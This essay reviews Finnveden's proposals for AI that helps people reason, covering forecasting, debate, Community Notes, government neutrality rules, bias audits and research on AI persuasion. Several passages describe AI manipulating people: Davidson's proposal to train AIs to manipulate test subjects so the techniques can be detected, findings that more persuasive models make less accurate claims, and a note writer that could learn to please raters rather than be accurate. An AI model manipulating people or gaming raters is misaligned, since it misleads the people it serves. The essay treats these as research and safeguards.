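Teaching the model to answer questions could also have given it modern knowledge, because developers normally use example answers written by modern people or modern AI. Finnveden had warned of a version of this problem, in which AI-written training text leaks what the AI that wrote it knew. To avoid this, Luo and colleagues built the example answers almost entirely from words in the old documents.

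They then measured how surprising 2,344 historical events were to the model. Surprise rose for events after 1913, while a modern model's stayed comparatively flat. But the model answered only 43 percent of a set of easy science questions correctly, compared with 77 percent for a smaller modern model, and did little better than guessing on a harder set. Researchers can apparently keep most knowledge of later events out of a model, but this one is too weak for them to learn much from it about good long-range judgement.

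AI could also supply more questions. Finnveden pictured some AIs writing questions about tomorrow's newspaper, others forecasting the answers, and others checking the forecasts against the paper the next day. ForecastBench's templates automate part of this, and Lee and colleagues generated 4,655 yes-or-no questions from ten templates and eleven games. But templates are much less flexible than what Finnveden had in mind. They can generate questions about whether a share price will rise, but they can't turn news of a new border dispute into a clear question.

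### Helping people judge contested claims

Progress is harder to measure when people disagree about the answer and no event will settle it. For such questions, Finnveden suggests scalable oversight. In a debate, for example, two AIs argue opposite sides and a person decides which is right. The hope is that an honest debater can expose a false argument that the judge would otherwise have missed. Researchers can test this by having people judge debates on questions beyond their knowledge and asking experts to check the verdicts.

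Finnveden wants such experiments on controversial subjects, because results from technical subjects may not carry over. An expert can demonstrate a hidden flaw in a program but not the consequences of a deal between the United States and China on transformative AI, and people's politics will affect which arguments about the deal they find convincing. The experts who would normally check the verdicts may be just as divided. Researchers could partly avoid this problem by choosing questions within a contested subject that events will later settle, and testing whether people forecast the answers better after a debate.

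Finnveden also recommends Tom Davidson's proposal to train AIs to manipulate people in tests, then study the techniques the AIs use and learn to detect them. Finnveden would use this method to train systems to point out arguments that persuade people whether or not the conclusion is true.

Suppose an AI argues sometimes for the right answer and sometimes for the wrong one, and researchers measure how far people's beliefs move. Claims about what "insiders privately admit" move people 15 percentage points towards the AI's answer, whether it is right or wrong. A calculation that people can check moves them 15 points towards a right answer but only 3 towards a wrong one. A warning system should then flag the first technique but not the second. Most arguments wouldn't differ this clearly, and a stronger AI might find techniques that never came up in the tests. The work also requires researchers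 to build AIs that are good at manipulating people, and to keep them secure.

### Philosophy and tools for thinking

Finnveden wants AI to help with philosophical questions that may soon become practical, such as which digital minds deserve moral consideration, how people should share power, and when they should stop deliberating and settle on their views. Because these questions have no known answers to check against, he suggests finding ways of reasoning that work on questions with known answers and then applying them to philosophy. For instance, he thinks that if Davidson's method produced good advice about which arguments to distrust, that advice would help in philosophy too.

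This seems reasonable for faults that occur in every subject, such as an argument that uses one word in two senses, but it is less convincing for judgements peculiar to philosophy. A system's strong record on elections is little evidence that it is right to trust the intuition that a perfect copy of a person would be the same person.

The reasoning tools he lists are more modest. An AI could check facts as someone reads, suggest rough estimates where no statistics exist, or turn a vague claim into one that can be tested. It could learn to argue for different political positions well enough that people who hold them would accept it as one of their own, and then report how each side would respond to an argument. It could also watch for common biases. For example, if someone resists a change only because they are used to the status quo, it might ask whether they would choose the status quo if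 they didn't already have it.

Another tool would search everything a person has told it for contradictory beliefs. In a footnote to the January list on his Substack, Finnveden credits Fin Moorhouse with the warning that this could make a mistaken worldview more extreme. For example, someone might be certain that NASA faked the moon landings but also believe that the Soviet Union would have exposed a fake. The tool would correctly point out that these beliefs conflict with the Soviet Union's silence. Rather than give up the belief they hold most firmly, the person might decide that the Soviets were in on it, which would make their beliefs more consistent but less accurate.

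A tool that also showed the evidence for each belief might do better, though someone so certain could dismiss the evidence too. Finnveden would want researchers to test whether any of these tools help people answer difficult questions.

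## Have the proposals on trust, institutions and persuasion law been carried out?

Better tools for finding the truth won't help much if decision-makers ignore them or trust worse ones. Finnveden's remaining proposals, which include both of his favourite projects, concern who should run AI advisers, how people could tell which ones deserve trust, and what the law should forbid.

### Organisations and tools

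Finnveden's model for the organisation he favoured was GiveWell, which recommends charities. He thinks many people trust GiveWell because it publishes its research in enough detail for others to check. An organisation that used the latest AI to review evidence and build models might do equally careful work on many more subjects, including social science and the technical questions behind policy. It could also train an AI to explain its findings.

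Finnveden also suggested tools for particular groups. One for government officials might explain difficult events quickly enough to help people keep up somewhat longer as the world changes faster. Others would help researchers, or members of the public facing a big decision such as whether to change careers.

In *The most interesting startup idea I've seen recently* (2024), Benjamin Todd called for new organisations of this kind and credited Shulman with the idea. He suggested starting with ordinary problems, perhaps in finance, to gain money and credibility. The organisation could give political leaders a free version, so that the leaders would already be using it when they suddenly had to make a huge decision about AI. He saw a conflict between staying independent and getting access to the best models, which AI companies control. The five existing projects he listed were forecasting groups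 and makers of research tools.

The field was still very small when the funding platform Manifund helped run a hackathon for it. According to Manifund's *AI for Epistemics Hackathon*, an organiser said, "All the people who care about it are maybe in this room right now." One participant built a browser extension that writes forecasting questions about the news page the user is reading.

The Future of Life Foundation (FLF), which helps start new projects, has since put more money into the field. Its *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* offered people $25,000 to $50,000 to work on pilot projects for 12 weeks in 2025. In 2026 FLF set aside about $200,000 for Epistack, a contest to find better ways of using AI to investigate a question and organise the evidence.

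FLF's *Lab leaks, black holes, and eggs* set three test cases: where COVID-19 came from, whether the Large Hadron Collider could create a dangerous black hole, and whether eggs are healthy. The COVID-19 case shows why even a very thorough investigation may not settle a dispute. In a $100,000 debate in 2024, two people argued for more than 15 hours, and both judges decided that the virus had spread naturally from animals. Yet when six statistical analyses of the same evidence were compared, the highest result was about 10²³ times the lowest.

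FLF wanted entrants to record the evidence for and against each claim, so that later investigators could check and extend the work. This is close to the GiveWell model, although the contest paid for methods and prototypes rather than a permanent research organisation. FLF also planned to use the tools to set its own strategy, and thought good ones could affect how it spends millions of dollars a year.

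*$5,000 and other good things I got from FLF's Epistack contest* (Lewis, 2026) describes HowTruthful, a website that shows one statement at a time with the arguments for and against it. Users rate each argument from 1 to 5 and can open it to see the arguments behind it. Bruce Lewis's prize-winning entry uses AI to extract these arguments from documents and videos but leaves people to judge them. The contest judges called it promising and said that more work on the underlying system might turn a personal tool into one that many people could share. Roughly 200 people joined the contest's online forum, and some have kept improving their projects.

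In December 2025, Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025), which thanks Finnveden among others for input, described five tools that near-term AI might make possible:

- notes that add missing context to misleading content anywhere on the internet;
- highlighting for sentences that persuade by misleading;
- records of how reliable public figures have been on each subject;
- tests of whether AI systems are honest, unbiased and precise;
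- a way to trace any claim back to its original evidence.

Cost would limit some of these. Someone might read 30 pages in an hour, with 20 sentences on each. If the highlighting tool queries a model five times per sentence, using 1,000 tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) each time, it would use 30 × 20 × 5 × 1,000 = 3 million tokens in that hour. Forethought estimated the cost at a minimum of $1 and perhaps hundreds of dollars. That is too much for most casual reading but little for an article with a million readers, because they could all use the same highlights.

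Getting people to use the tools may be harder. They would do the most good if they reached almost everyone, but most people won't look for them. Forethought therefore suggests building them into websites people already visit, or selling them to experts whose work the public relies on. It hopes the tools would help mainly by changing what people say, since politicians and companies would have less reason to mislead if readers could easily catch them. According to Forethought, developers had still not built some of the tools that were already feasible in April 2026.

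### AI-written notes on X

The context notes are an exception, at least on the social network X, where Community Notes lets users write short corrections to posts. X shows a note to everyone only if people who normally disagree rate it as helpful. Since September 2025, outside developers have been able to run AI systems that write notes. X labels these notes as AI-generated, but people still decide which ones appear.

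Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that AI writers have helped raise the daily number of notes rated helpful by 86 percent. In June 2026, 42 percent of the posts with a helpful note had only AI-written helpful notes. Their system wrote 52 percent of all helpful notes while using 22 percent of users' ratings. They work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, so they are assessing their own product, although the ratings data and the software are public.

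X limits how many notes each AI writer can publish a day based on a score, which is the writer's helpful notes minus its unhelpful ones, divided by its total. The score leaves out notes that too few people have rated. If a writer has 100 notes with enough ratings, of which 25 are helpful, 5 are unhelpful and 70 are undecided, its score is (25 − 5) / 100 = 20 percent. A writer with that score can publish the maximum of 500 notes a day, while one with a score of 10 percent can publish only 50. On average, 10.4 percent of human writers' notes are rated helpful and 9.0 percent unhelpful, which would give them a score of about 1.4 percent.

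An independent trial also favours the AI notes, though less clearly. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. X showed 13 percent of the AI notes and 18 percent of the human ones, but the AI could start only after enough users had flagged a post, so its notes usually came later and received fewer ratings.

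Li and Bakker therefore looked at individual ratings, counting "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. Politically neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher on average, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. When Li and Bakker used only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes still had higher helpfulness scores but were not significantly more likely to qualify for display.

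These results measure what people find helpful, which may differ from what is true. Miller and colleagues' system uses a model trained on past ratings to choose between its drafts, so it could learn to please raters without becoming more accurate. Having to satisfy people with opposing views makes this harder, but a mistake both sides share could still get through.

### Advice for governments

Finnveden's model for government is the Congressional Budget Office, which gives the US Congress non-partisan estimates of what policies will cost. Congress created it in the 1970s to depend less on the Office of Management and Budget, which works for the president. A similar agency for AI could advise on policy without relying on AI companies' products or systems developed by the president's staff.

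He also suggested a less demanding alternative, a law requiring all government AI to be neutral and honest, with a non-partisan body to check that it was. Both proposals depend on the veil of ignorance, since parties will agree more easily to such a body before they know what the AI will say. In August 2024 he added that the agency must be non-partisan "in practice and not only in name". He also wanted opposition parties to get powerful AI advisers at about the same time as governments, so that each could check the other.

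The United States has adopted part of the alternative. In July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which tells federal agencies to buy only language models that meet its standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Suppliers can meet some of the requirements by disclosing the instructions they give a model or their test results.

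The main difference from Finnveden's proposal is who does the checking. The order assigned the writing of detailed guidance to the Office of Management and Budget, whose influence Congress had wanted to balance. Agencies then put the requirements into their contracts and decide whether suppliers have met them. All of them answer to the president. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma, and a later president from the other party could write an order with a different example. An independent checker would be less likely to change its idea of neutrality after an election.

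### How people could tell which AI to trust

A neutral checker would still need a way to judge a model. Finnveden suggests, among other things, that an AI give a long justification with each answer, ideally one that people can check step by step. If the justification is sound, it matters less why the model wrote it.

Another is for developers to explain how they trained the model, so that outsiders can look for sources of bias. Publishing all the training data would give away something valuable, and there would be too much of it to check. Finnveden therefore saw promise in Constitutional AI, an Anthropic method in which a short set of written principles guides much of the training. A developer can publish the principles without the data.

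Developers now publish documents of this kind, including Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI's Model Spec, which was updated in October 2026. People can use them to check whether a model behaves as its developer says it should, but the documents don't prove that the developer trained the model as described. Finnveden suggested outside auditors and protection for whistleblowers as ways to check this. A government that can train its own models could also repeat some of the developer's experiments. Most people would have to rely on a model's track record or on the opinion of someone they trust.

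Finnveden proposed surveys to find out what would persuade officials, AI researchers and voters of different parties that a model was trustworthy. If people turned out to trust AI too readily, the useful work would be to explain its faults. He warned that people are poor at predicting how they would react to an imaginary situation, especially when their reaction would depend on other people's. Li and Bakker's trial avoids this problem because it records how people judged real notes they knew an AI had written. Raters tended to say these notes used more neutral language and better sources, so a visible label doesn't necessarily make people distrust AI.

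Finnveden also wanted independent evaluators to publish regular reports on how truthful popular models are. A report might give the share of a model's statements that were clearly true, debatable or clearly false, and the results of tests for lying. It would also show whether the model contradicts itself when it talks to different people.

*Hackathon categories*, an undated list of project ideas, suggests a finer measure called "microlies". An obvious falsehood counts as one lie, and a slightly misleading statement counts as a small fraction of one. Two chatbots might both avoid obvious falsehoods, but one could still score much worse because it often leaves out important qualifications.

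Bias is easier to test by changing one detail of a question and comparing the answers. For example, an evaluator could describe a safety failure at a rival AI company and ask a model how serious it was, then ask again with only the company's name changed to that of the model's developer. If the model rates the failure 8 out of 10 for the rival and 5 for its developer, it is probably biased. Forethought recommends such "flip tests" for political and commercial bias, and suggests changing the tests from time to time so that developers can't simply train models to pass them.

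Anthropic published a political test of this type in November 2025. The test gives a model matching requests from opposing political viewpoints and compares the quality of its answers. Anthropic designed the test and used it on its own models, so its results are weaker evidence than the independent audits Finnveden wanted. But Anthropic also published the materials others need to repeat the test.

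### How well AI persuades

Finnveden's other favourite project was legislation to limit the use of AI for persuasion. Researchers have since run large-scale tests of how persuasive AI is.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 participants and 19 language models, some of which had extra training in persuasion. The experiments covered 707 political issues, and the researchers checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims.

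Extra training made models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and different instructions up to 27 percent, according to the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025). These increases are relative, so if an ordinary conversation moved people's opinions by 8 points, one with a model 51 percent more persuasive would move them by about 12.

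In a separate experiment with more than 2,000 people, a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her in about six minutes, according to Bailey and Torres (2025) in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that other studies have found changes of opinion of 10 percentage points or more. In its own experiments, AI conversations also had sizeable effects on political behaviour.

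In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the models that gave people the most factual claims were the most persuasive. The number of claims accounted for roughly half of the differences in persuasiveness that the researchers could explain. More persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. The researchers counted a claim as accurate if it scored more than 50 out of 100, which is a fairly low standard. However, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports that using average scores gave substantively the same results.

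This weakens the encouraging evidence Finnveden cited in 2024, that models were better at persuading people of truths than of falsehoods. It does not show that false claims are more persuasive than true ones, because a model made to produce many claims may simply make more mistakes. A company that trains its chatbot only to persuade people may make it less truthful without intending to.

AI's main advantage over human persuaders may be how much information it can provide. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that the number of checkable claims could account for much of the gap in persuasiveness between AI and expert humans. People who made more claims were also more persuasive.

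### What the law covers

Finnveden thought a natural target for legislation was AI that political campaigns pay for and use to talk to voters. The law could require the AI to cite a source for every claim and to take the same positions with everyone. A candidate's chatbot then couldn't promise drivers cheaper petrol while telling environmentalists that petrol taxes would rise. He thought it would plausibly be a good thing if these rules made campaign chatbots too dull to use.

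The experiments give some support to the citation rule, because it would apply to the factual claims that seem to make AI persuasive. The rule would make invented facts easier to catch, but a chatbot could still mislead people by presenting only the true facts that help its side. The consistency rule would not prevent this either if the chatbot gave everyone the same selection.

The European Union's rules on political advertising, which have applied since October 2025, require advertisers to label political adverts and say who paid for them, and restrict the use of personal data to choose who sees them. A chatbot that a campaign pays for may well count as an advert, but these rules do not require it to cite sources or be consistent. The EU's AI Act bans AI that uses manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways that cause significant harm. This sets a much higher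 threshold than Finnveden's proposals, because a regulator would have to show both the distortion and the harm.

The law has gone furthest on telling people when they are talking to an AI. California already had such a law when Finnveden wrote. Since 2019 it has been illegal there to pass a bot off as human in order to sell people something or influence their vote. A newer California law, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to tell users that they are talking to an AI if users might reasonably think otherwise. The AI Act contains a broader duty, due to apply from August 2026, to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious.

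Disclosure helps people recognise a machine posing as a person, but it doesn't stop a chatbot from overwhelming them with one-sided facts.

Finnveden also wanted to make it harder, or illegal, for one organisation to pay another to change what its chatbot says. If a bank paid a chatbot's developer to have its savings account recommended, a user asking for advice might never suspect it, whereas an advert beside the answer would be visible. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test adverts in ChatGPT, it promised to label them, keep them separate from the answers and not let them influence what the chatbot said. That is the separation Finnveden wanted, but a company can change its own policy more easily than it can change a law. The audits he proposed could also check whether a chatbot's answers favour companies more after they start advertising.

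He was more cautious about banning AI from saying false things. In the Forethought follow-up, he wrote that such a law might be good if it covered only blatant falsehoods and officials applied it reasonably, but that it could be very bad if it became a tool for pushing political agendas. For example, a government that was sure of the origin of COVID-19 might have banned chatbots from saying that the virus probably came from a laboratory, while analysts were still reaching very different conclusions from the same evidence. A rule against AI contradicting itself carries less of this risk, because an official can show that a chatbot told two voters opposite things without deciding which was true.
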